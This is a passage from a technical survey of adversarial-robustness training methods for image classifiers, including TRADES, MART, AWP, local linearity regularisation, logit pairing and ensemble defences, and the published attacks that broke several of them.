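In both constructions, the two classes overlap or touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), on which Bai and colleagues relied, checked whether this is true of real images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while twice the usual budget is only about 0.062. For the house numbers in SVHN, the minimum is 0.094 once three duplicate or very noisy images are removed from more than 73,000. For MNIST it is 0.737, more than twice even the large budget of 0.3.

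They then proved that such a gap allows a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. The proof assumes that points from different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. For an unperturbed image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation of size r can change each score by at most 1, so no wrong class can score lower than the correct one.

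This classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, but a training program has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this limitation can be severe. Its theorem covers a family of two-class tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them because a single feature reveals the label. But an attacker can alter that feature, and the rule linking the robust features to the label is too arbitrary to infer from examples, so no learning algorithm averages even 51% robust accuracy across the family.

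The standard image datasets may therefore contain too little data for any method to find an accurate and robust classifier, even if one exists. Yang and colleagues instead blame current training methods. They found that PGD training and two related methods produced the smoothest networks they tested, but that all three did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for the two related methods. This evidence is about as consistent with a shortage of data as with a flaw in the methods.

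### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turned their split into a training method called TRADES. Natural and boundary error both count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth substitute. For natural error, the substitute is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. Boundary error occurs when some allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction, so its substitute is the largest gap between the clean and perturbed predictions:

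min over θ of E [ CE(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ].

f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It equals the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes and is zero when the lists are identical. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound of the same kind holds for every dataset. The multi-class version is a heuristic extension.

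Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223. The divergence between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193.

With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.223 + 6 × 0.193, or about 1.38. Plain PGD training uses only the loss on the perturbed image, −log 0.5 = 0.693. If the network gave 0.5 on both images, the divergence would be zero and the two losses would be equal. TRADES therefore penalises the change in the prediction much more heavily than PGD training does.

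The search also differs from the one in PGD training, because it maximises the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. The divergence is at its minimum on the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. At β = 0.1, PGD accuracy was 26.5% and clean accuracy was 91.3%.

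Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES, with β = 6 and a Wide ResNet, reached 56.43% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, about nine points above the published figure for the original PGD-trained network. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% under AutoAttack, still about nine points ahead of the original network. The lead shrank to about half a point against a better PGD-trained baseline. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares both methods on the same type of Wide ResNet, using the best point in training for each, and reports 52.60% for PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES under AutoAttack. This agrees with what Rice and colleagues found using PGD attacks.

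Bai and colleagues list an implausible 84.03% accuracy for TRADES. The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of a network trained with β = 1, under an attack they call Carlini–Wagner. Their version of that attack was very weak, since PGD cut the same network's accuracy to 48.90%.

Two older penalties in the same comparison don't search for the worst perturbation. One penalises changes in the output under random noise, and the other large gradients with respect to the input. Networks trained with them kept about 95% clean accuracy, but their accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.15% and 0% respectively. So most of the robustness of TRADES seems to come from the search it shares with PGD training.

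### Splitting the divergence in two

The divergence in TRADES depends on both the clean and the perturbed prediction, so it changes the network in two ways at once. Write a for the class scores on the clean image and b for those on the perturbed image, with p and q the corresponding probabilities. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the perturbed score of class j is

qⱼ − pⱼ,

which is also the gradient of a cross-entropy loss that uses the clean prediction as its label. With respect to the clean score of class j, the gradient is

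Σₖ pⱼpₖ [(aⱼ − aₖ) − (bⱼ − bₖ)],

which is the gradient of a squared error. The error compares the differences between class scores on the two images and gives each pair of classes the weight pⱼpₖ.

Cui and colleagues built their decoupled divergence loss on this result. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, also start from the split between squared error and cross-entropy. With a separate weight on each part, the loss becomes

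(α/4) × Σⱼₖ wⱼₖ [(aⱼ − aₖ) − (bⱼ − bₖ)]² − β × Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ,

where the training program treats p in the second part as fixed.

In the example above, the clean scores differ by log 4 = 1.386 and the perturbed scores are equal, so the regularisation term's gradient with respect to the correct class's clean score is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.222, or 1.33 after multiplying by β = 6. The clean cross-entropy contributes only −0.2. The sum is positive, so the clean side of the TRADES loss, taken alone, makes the network less confident in a correct answer. This probably explains part of the drop in clean accuracy under TRADES.

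The split also shows that the weight pⱼpₖ almost vanishes when the clean prediction is confident, falling from 0.16 for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.01. It shows too that the squared error in the original divergence adjusts only the clean scores. Cui and colleagues replace each image's weights with averages for its class, and let the squared error adjust both sets of scores. Splitting the divergence does not change any gradient, so any gain must come from these changes or from reweighting the two parts.

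### MART

TRADES applies the same β to every image. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) instead gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. With x′ for the perturbed image, its loss is

BCE(f(x′), y) + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) × (1 − f_y(x)),

where f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. An image on which that probability is 0.2 gets four times the weight of one on which it is 0.8. The first term is a boosted cross-entropy:

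BCE = −log f_y(x′) − log(1 − highest wrong probability on x′).

It adds a second penalty when the model assigns a high probability to one wrong class. In the running example, both logarithms equal 0.693, so the term is their sum, 1.386.

MART's advantage over PGD training depends on the attack. In the comparison on a Wide ResNet, MART had 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 56.10% for PGD training. A 100-step attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy removed nearly all of that lead, leaving 54.58% against 54.19%. Under AutoAttack, MART fell behind, with 51.10% against 52.60%. MART thus seems to make cross-entropy less useful for finding adversarial examples, and part of its apparent robustness disappears when the attacker uses another loss.

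### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method with a second search over the weights, adds no penalty to the formula but changes where the training program evaluates the loss. The shift v in the weights has a separate limit for each layer l:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖.

The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size means little. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

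For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It perturbs the images with ten steps of PGD.
2. It takes one step in the direction that raises the batch's loss, moving each layer's weights by at most γ times their size (0.5% in the main experiments).
3. It computes the gradient at these shifted weights, makes the usual update and then removes the shift.

This adds about 8% to the training time. Random shifts don't work as a substitute, because they flattened the loss to the same extent only when they were as large as the weights themselves, and shifts that large made the network hard to train.

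The case for flatness rests on a comparison of several methods, in which those with a flatter loss around their final weights had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. But a small gap does not guarantee high robust accuracy. PGD training with early stopping had the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because its robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60% when it stopped.

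The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for three methods with and without AWP. All use the same type of Wide ResNet.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| PGD training with AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |
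| MART with AWP | 84.43% | 60.68% | 54.23% |

AWP's gains, unlike MART's lead, remain under AutoAttack. It adds 1.4 points of robust accuracy to PGD training and 3.1 points each to TRADES and MART, and also raises the clean accuracy of TRADES. For a method that also trains on extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy rises only 0.5 points, from 59.53% to 60.05%.

The likely reason is that AWP and extra data both reduce robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that AWP's gain comes mainly from this reduction, and that large weight perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy reached during training. The original AWP results fit this explanation. On a smaller ResNet under 20-step PGD, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by about ten points, from 44.4% to 54.7%, but raised the best figure during training by only 2.6 points, to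 55.4%.

AWP still did better than early stopping alone. A harder test would compare it with PGD training that uses both early stopping and averaged weights, since Pan and Yao's benchmark shows how much averaging alone can add.

### Local linearity

Single-step attacks fail when the loss is far from linear within the budget, which suggests penalising the departure from linearity. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure its largest value:

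γ(ε, x) = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |.

(This γ is unrelated to the limit in AWP.) The definition leads directly to a bound. For any allowed δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

An attack can therefore raise the loss only as far as the gradient predicts, plus the error in that prediction. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both parts:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|,

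where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails most badly. If the clean loss is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.5 and the largest prediction error is 0.3, the loss at any allowed perturbation is at most 1.0. As in PGD training, the program has to estimate the maximum by gradient steps.

LLR needs far fewer of those steps. When Qin and colleagues trained networks against PGD with one or two steps, the loss became jagged and accuracy fell to 0% under their strongest attack. LLR with two steps kept 44.50% accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for PGD training with 30 steps. On the same hardware, LLR trained in 7 hours and PGD took 36.

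Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is one of the most reliable in the field. They reported 52.81% robust accuracy, against 49.79% for PGD training and 50.53% for TRADES in their own tests. Their evaluation used up to 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Of the 49 networks Croce and Hein tested, theirs was the only one whose published figure did not fall under AutoAttack, which measured 52.84%. But here too the lead over PGD training came from a weak baseline, because Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which used early stopping, kept 53.42% under AutoAttack.

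LLR's lead on ImageNet is less well supported because it was measured with an untargeted attack on 1,000 images. The lead may persist under a stronger attack, since on CIFAR-10, switching from that attack to one that tries every wrong class lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for PGD training and only 2.1 for LLR. On ImageNet at a perturbation size of 16/255, the lead disappeared, with LLR at 6.1% accuracy and PGD training at 6.3%.

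An earlier method that penalises the curvature of the loss was less robust. Its published accuracy of 41.4% on CIFAR-10 fell to 38.5% under AutoAttack, well below the accuracy of the original PGD-trained network.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Logits are the class scores before softmax, written z(x) here. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added the squared difference between the clean and perturbed logits to the training loss J:

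J + λ × average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖².

On ImageNet at 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for their version of PGD training, which mixed clean and perturbed images. The best earlier result was 1.5%. A sevenfold improvement over PGD training on the hardest standard dataset would have been a major advance, but the strongest attacks they tested took only ten steps.

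Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code significantly reduced the network's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not strictly refute the 27.9% figure, which nobody outside the team could check.

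Plots of the loss around test images suggested why the short attacks had failed. Near some images, the loss was lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network. The attack still succeeded when given more steps.

A penalty can make a network look more robust than it is because training measures the penalty only at the points its own attack reaches. The measured penalty falls if no damaging perturbation remains within the budget, but it also falls if a small peak in the loss near the image stops the attack while the loss stays high further out. Weight updates favour whichever change lowers the measured loss fastest, and creating such a peak may be much easier than removing every damaging perturbation. A short test attack then stops at the same peak. Catastrophic overfitting is a similar failure, and the departure from linearity that local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises measures it directly.

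Kannan and colleagues also proposed two penalties that need less computation because they use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained networks with these penalties and attacked them with larger steps, more steps and many random starts. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

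| Training | 40-step PGD, one start | 200 larger steps, one start | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two penalties that take little compute seemed robust mostly because a single attack rarely started from a point where it could succeed. PGD training lost only about seven points. Adding adversarial logit pairing to PGD training appeared to help under the weakest attack but hurt under the strongest.

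The pairing term still brought some measured gains. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on otherwise clean images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, about 3 to 4 points more than networks trained with PGD alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding the term to PGD training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real or due to a distorted loss.

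The search for perturbations is a more likely cause of the failure on ImageNet than the penalty, since TRADES penalises nearly the same gap and has remained robust under AutoAttack. TRADES looks for the perturbation that most increases its own penalty. Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted examples, which push an image towards one wrong class and so may miss worse perturbations towards others. Engstrom and colleagues point to this departure from the min-max problem, and Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that untargeted training examples give more robustness.

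### Recent losses and theory

Newer losses mostly refine the divergence. *RegMix* applies it to fast training, where each image has an initial perturbation, found without a new gradient, and a final one. Liu and Ojha replace the usual squared distance between the network's outputs on these two with a divergence in each direction, and add a third term that compares the final output with the clean one:

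α × KL(final ‖ initial) + β × KL(initial ‖ final) + γ × KL(final ‖ clean).

They usually set β and γ to about half of α. They report that the method consistently beats FGSM-PGI and a later version of it under AutoAttack. Both are single-step methods, so this is a gain for training that uses little compute. The result doesn't show that the loss would improve on PGD training with averaged weights, which FGSM-PGI only roughly matched in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

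Researchers have made more theoretical progress on weight penalties for simple classifiers. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues derive exact formulas for the error of adversarially trained two-class models when the number of inputs is very large. They find that when data are scarce, the choice of norm for the penalty matters more as the perturbation grows. This may be because an ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, which a penalty on ‖w‖₁ limits directly and a penalty on ‖w‖₂ limits only loosely. Deep networks have no such simple link between weights and margin.

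## Ensemble methods

Researchers use "ensemble" for two methods. In one, a developer trains a network on adversarial examples made against other networks. In the other, a developer trains several networks and combines their predictions, hoping that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. The first method uses this transfer to produce training examples, while the second tries to prevent it among the combined networks.

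### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) wanted to fix single-step training on ImageNet, where multi-step training had not yet succeeded. Training a network on its own single-step examples can produce gradient masking instead of robustness, as in catastrophic overfitting.

Tramèr et al. found gradient masking in an adversarially trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network. At ε = 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4% under a white-box single-step attack but only 63.7% under the same attack transferred from an undefended network. When the white-box attacker first took a small random step, accuracy fell to 35.2%. Examples made against this network were also unusually weak against other networks, so training had weakened the attack more than it had made the network robust.

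Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks. For each batch, the training program picks either the current network or one of two or three fixed, pretrained networks, and perturbs half the images to make that network misclassify them. The network in training can't weaken examples that come from a fixed network. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracies in percent. The last column is the lowest accuracy under about 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

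| Network | Source of training examples | Clean | White-box, single step | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two others | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three others | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
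| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two others | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

Adding a third fixed network improved results by only 0.6 points under transferred attacks and worsened them by 13 points under the white-box attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the benefit comes mainly from using examples that don't depend on the network being trained, and much less from the variety of those examples.

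The method did not make networks robust to white-box attacks. Under iterative attacks and single-step attacks with a random start, the networks did about as badly as those trained only on their own adversarial examples. Inception v3's accuracy fell to roughly 42% after two gradient steps, so a full PGD attack would probably have reduced it to very little.

The black-box results were better at first. The Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. An accompanying theorem limits the error under future transferred attacks, but only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Kannan and colleagues soon found a stronger attack, using examples transferred from their own network to cut the 66.6% accuracy in the table to 47.1%. In an addendum from April 2020,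 Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues report that the best transferred attack by then reduced their most robust network to 22% accuracy. They add that their method had been superseded by multi-step adversarial training, which others had since scaled to ImageNet.

### Training several networks to fail differently

The argument for combining networks is that an attack is less likely to fool a majority of them than to fool a single one. If an attack fools each member of an ensemble with probability 0.2, independently of the others, it fools a majority of three members with probability 0.104 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.012. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that under such assumptions the risk falls exponentially with the number of members, and gives similar bounds for weakly correlated failures.

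Networks trained on the same data usually fail on the same inputs, so researchers have tried to impose diversity during training. Four well-known methods do this, each with a different measure of diversity.

**ADP** (adaptive diversity promoting) works on the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, take each member's list of probabilities, remove the correct class and scale the rest to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

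det(MᵀM),

the squared volume that the lists span. For two members it equals 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if both members rank the wrong classes identically and 1 if they put their remaining probability on entirely different classes. All the members can still agree on the correct class, so clean accuracy need not suffer. The training loss subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of this diversity, and also a multiple of the entropy of the averaged prediction. Without the entropy term, the best solution would give the correct class a probability of 1 and leave nothing to diversify.

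**GAL** (gradient alignment loss) compares gradients. If two members' losses rise in different directions, a step that harms one should do little to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add this penalty to the loss:

log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

where g_a and g_b are two members' input gradients and the sum covers every pair. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members.

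GAL was designed for black-box attacks and tested only against those. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20s had 8.6% accuracy under the worst of five transferred attacks, while a GAL ensemble had 50.0%. Ensemble adversarial training reached 65.9%, and combining it with GAL raised accuracy to 71.3%.

**DVERGE** works on the features that make each member vulnerable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start with two training images, say a ship x_s and a dog x. They search within ε of the ship for an image z that one member's layer l represents as nearly as possible like the dog:

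minimise ‖f_l(z) − f_l(x)‖² subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε.

The altered image still looks like a ship but contains features that one member of the ensemble mistakes for a dog. The method then trains all the other members to classify the image as a ship, and repeats this for each member in turn. No member trains on examples made against itself, so each can keep fragile features that improve its accuracy on clean images, provided the others don't share them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed the method to resist transferred attacks, and suggest adding adversarial training for white-box robustness.

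**TRS** (transferability reduced smooth) adds a condition that GAL lacks. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at nearly every point and still have decision boundaries that almost coincide, if those boundaries are jagged enough. *TRS* (2021) therefore trains for smoothness as well. It calls a network β-smooth if

‖∇L(x₁) − ∇L(x₂)‖ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all pairs of inputs. When β is small, the gradient at an image also describes the loss some distance away, so perpendicular gradients limit transfer across the whole budget. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on both properties.

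### Why low transfer does not protect the joint prediction

The voting calculation assumes that the attacker targets one member and hopes the others fail too. A white-box attacker can instead search for a perturbation that fools several members at once, so their failures are no longer independent.

Perpendicular gradients do little to protect an ensemble from an ℓ∞ attack. Suppose one member's gradient is zero except in the left half of the image, and another's is zero except in the right half. The cosine between them is zero, and to a first approximation an attack on one member has no effect on the other. But an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can perturb the left half against the first member and the right half against the second, raising each loss by as much as a separate attack would.

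An ℓ2 budget makes the joint attack only somewhat harder. With N perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along their sum raises each loss by 1/√N as much as a separate attack would, which is 58% for three members and 45% for five. Ordinary networks fail at perturbations far below the usual budgets, so weakening the attack by a factor of about two rarely protects them.

Gradients that point in opposite directions would be a real obstacle to an attacker, but no more than two members can all have gradients opposite to each other. The average cosine over all pairs of N members can't fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five. Even when three gradients are spread as widely as possible, a step midway between two of them raises both members' losses, and two of three members are enough to win a majority vote.

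### Breaks of diverse ensembles

In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues tested the three ensembles that seemed strongest, and all three failed.

ADP's designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual perturbation budget. Their attack took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel perturbation that started at −ε could get no further than zero, and from a uniform random start the average perturbation reached only about three quarters of the budget. This probably explains why Tramèr and colleagues found that an otherwise identical attack starting from the clean image did more damage. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, starting from a badly distorted image and moving back towards the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and to zero when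 repeated.

The second ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of ones and zeros, each member predicts one digit, and the ensemble picks the class with the nearest codeword. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and cited the declining accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. But at that budget an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. The ensemble had appeared robust because a chain of functions made its gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed those functions and used a better loss cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

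The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' predicted probabilities instead of the vote, using 100 steps of PGD. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at an ε more than three times as large.

Ensembles have a mixed record outside image classification too. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes a study of network intrusion detectors in which a voting ensemble did not necessarily outperform single models under attack.

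### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence combines predictions from the layers of one network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. They trained a small classifier on each of several layers and gave the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions.

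In "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the scores from a network's layers with a rule called CrossMax, because an attacker can defeat a plain average by fooling one layer very strongly. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class. It then takes the median or, for layers of one network, the k-th highest score for each class. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, above the best published results. They took it as further support that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise.

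In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except for AutoAttack, which is a separate attack.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
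| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and averaging, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial images, then using those images against the real defence. The same idea had defeated EMPIR's vote. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and the layer it selects changes with the image, so its gradient is unreliable for anything beyond small changes to the image.

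The break is convincing but has limits. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used 100 test images, so each figure is uncertain by several points. They couldn't test the larger, adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Fort also found a bug in their first report that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The corrected results still put the defence far below plain PGD training. They also show that recognisable perturbations are not reliable evidence of robustness.

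### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

An ensemble starts from a better position when each member is robust on its own. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s using six earlier diversity methods, each combined with adversarial training, and a new method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT).

CEAT concentrates on images that divide the ensemble. When it trains member a, it compares the probabilities h_b and h_c that the other two members give the correct class. It then adds a penalty on the change in member a's output between the clean image x and the perturbed image x′:

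μ × exp(μ|h_b − h_c|) × ‖f_a(x′) − f_a(x)‖².

With μ = 5, an image on which the other two members give 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 33 times the weight of one on which they agree. Member a has the deciding vote on such images. A similar term, weighted by λ, pulls the output on clean images towards the correct label.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
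| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT (λ = 1, μ = 5) | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

These results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. LAFED diversifies the ensemble members' internal features, and FASTEN is a faster method that also separates features by class.

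CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 4 points higher than FASTEN's, but the collaboration may not account for most of that lead. When Li and colleagues removed all the added terms, the remaining ensemble had 56.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 5 points above FASTEN. Weighting images by how much the members disagree added less than a point. The plain ensemble trains on adversarial examples generated against the joint prediction and uses a separate optimiser for each member. DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN train their members on attacks against single members, and ADP, GAL and TRS use one optimiser for all members.

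Training against the attack the ensemble will face therefore seems to be the most useful change, while the diversity penalties seem to add little or even do harm. The evidence has weaknesses. Li and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the plain version, and they note that raising μ improves accuracy under weak attacks but slightly reduces it under strong ones. They also list the same figures for GAL in two different ensembles, and do the same for TRS, which looks like a copying error.

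### Mixing a robust network with an accurate one

Another kind of ensemble pairs an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. If r(x) and s(x) are the robust and the ordinary network's class probabilities, the mixture predicts with

α r(x) + (1 − α) s(x).

Suppose a mixture averages the class probabilities of a robust network, with weight α, and an ordinary network, with weight 1 − α. An attacker can make the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class, which adds at most 1 − α to that class. The mixture is therefore still correct if the robust network's lead for the correct class is greater than (1 − α)/α, or 0.67 when α = 0.6. With the same α, if the robust network gives a wrong class 0.4 and the correct class 0.3 on a clean image, an ordinary network that gives the correct class 0.95 easily corrects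 the mistake.

Mixing a robust network with a standard one works well only if the robust network is very confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores, and it needs no further training. The mixture's robustness comes entirely from its robust member, so the aim is to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy rather than to raise robust accuracy. Reshaping scores can also mask gradients, so a fair test has to attack the whole mixture adaptively.

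### Comparison with one network of equal cost

Outperforming a single member is weak evidence for an ensemble method, because the ensemble uses more computation. With three members, training against the joint prediction and classifying an image each take about three times as much computation as with one. A developer could use the same computation for one larger network, and larger networks also tend to be more robust.

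Li and colleagues do not include that comparison. Adding a fourth ResNet-20 to CEAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.75% to about 53%, a small gain for a third more computation. Their results still appear to favour ensembles. Three standard ResNet-20s have about 0.8 million weights in total, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million, yet the three-network CEAT ensemble scored slightly higher than the 50.5% that Pan and Yao measured for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with averaged weights. Adversarial training usually depends so much on model size that this result would be remarkable, and it needs an independent test with an attack designed for the ensemble.

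Unlike an ensemble, weight averaging adds no computation at classification time. It gained about 6 points in Pan and Yao's benchmark, more than CEAT's added terms gained over its own plain ensemble under PGD.

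## More and better training data

Since 2019, the largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have come from data-centric methods.

### Why robustness takes more examples

A classifier can need far more examples to resist attacks than to do well on clean inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple task with two classes and d input values. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example is yθ plus random noise, where θ is a fixed list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the task just easy enough to learn from a single example. A linear classifier that uses that example multiplied by its label as its weights w has an error of at most 1%.

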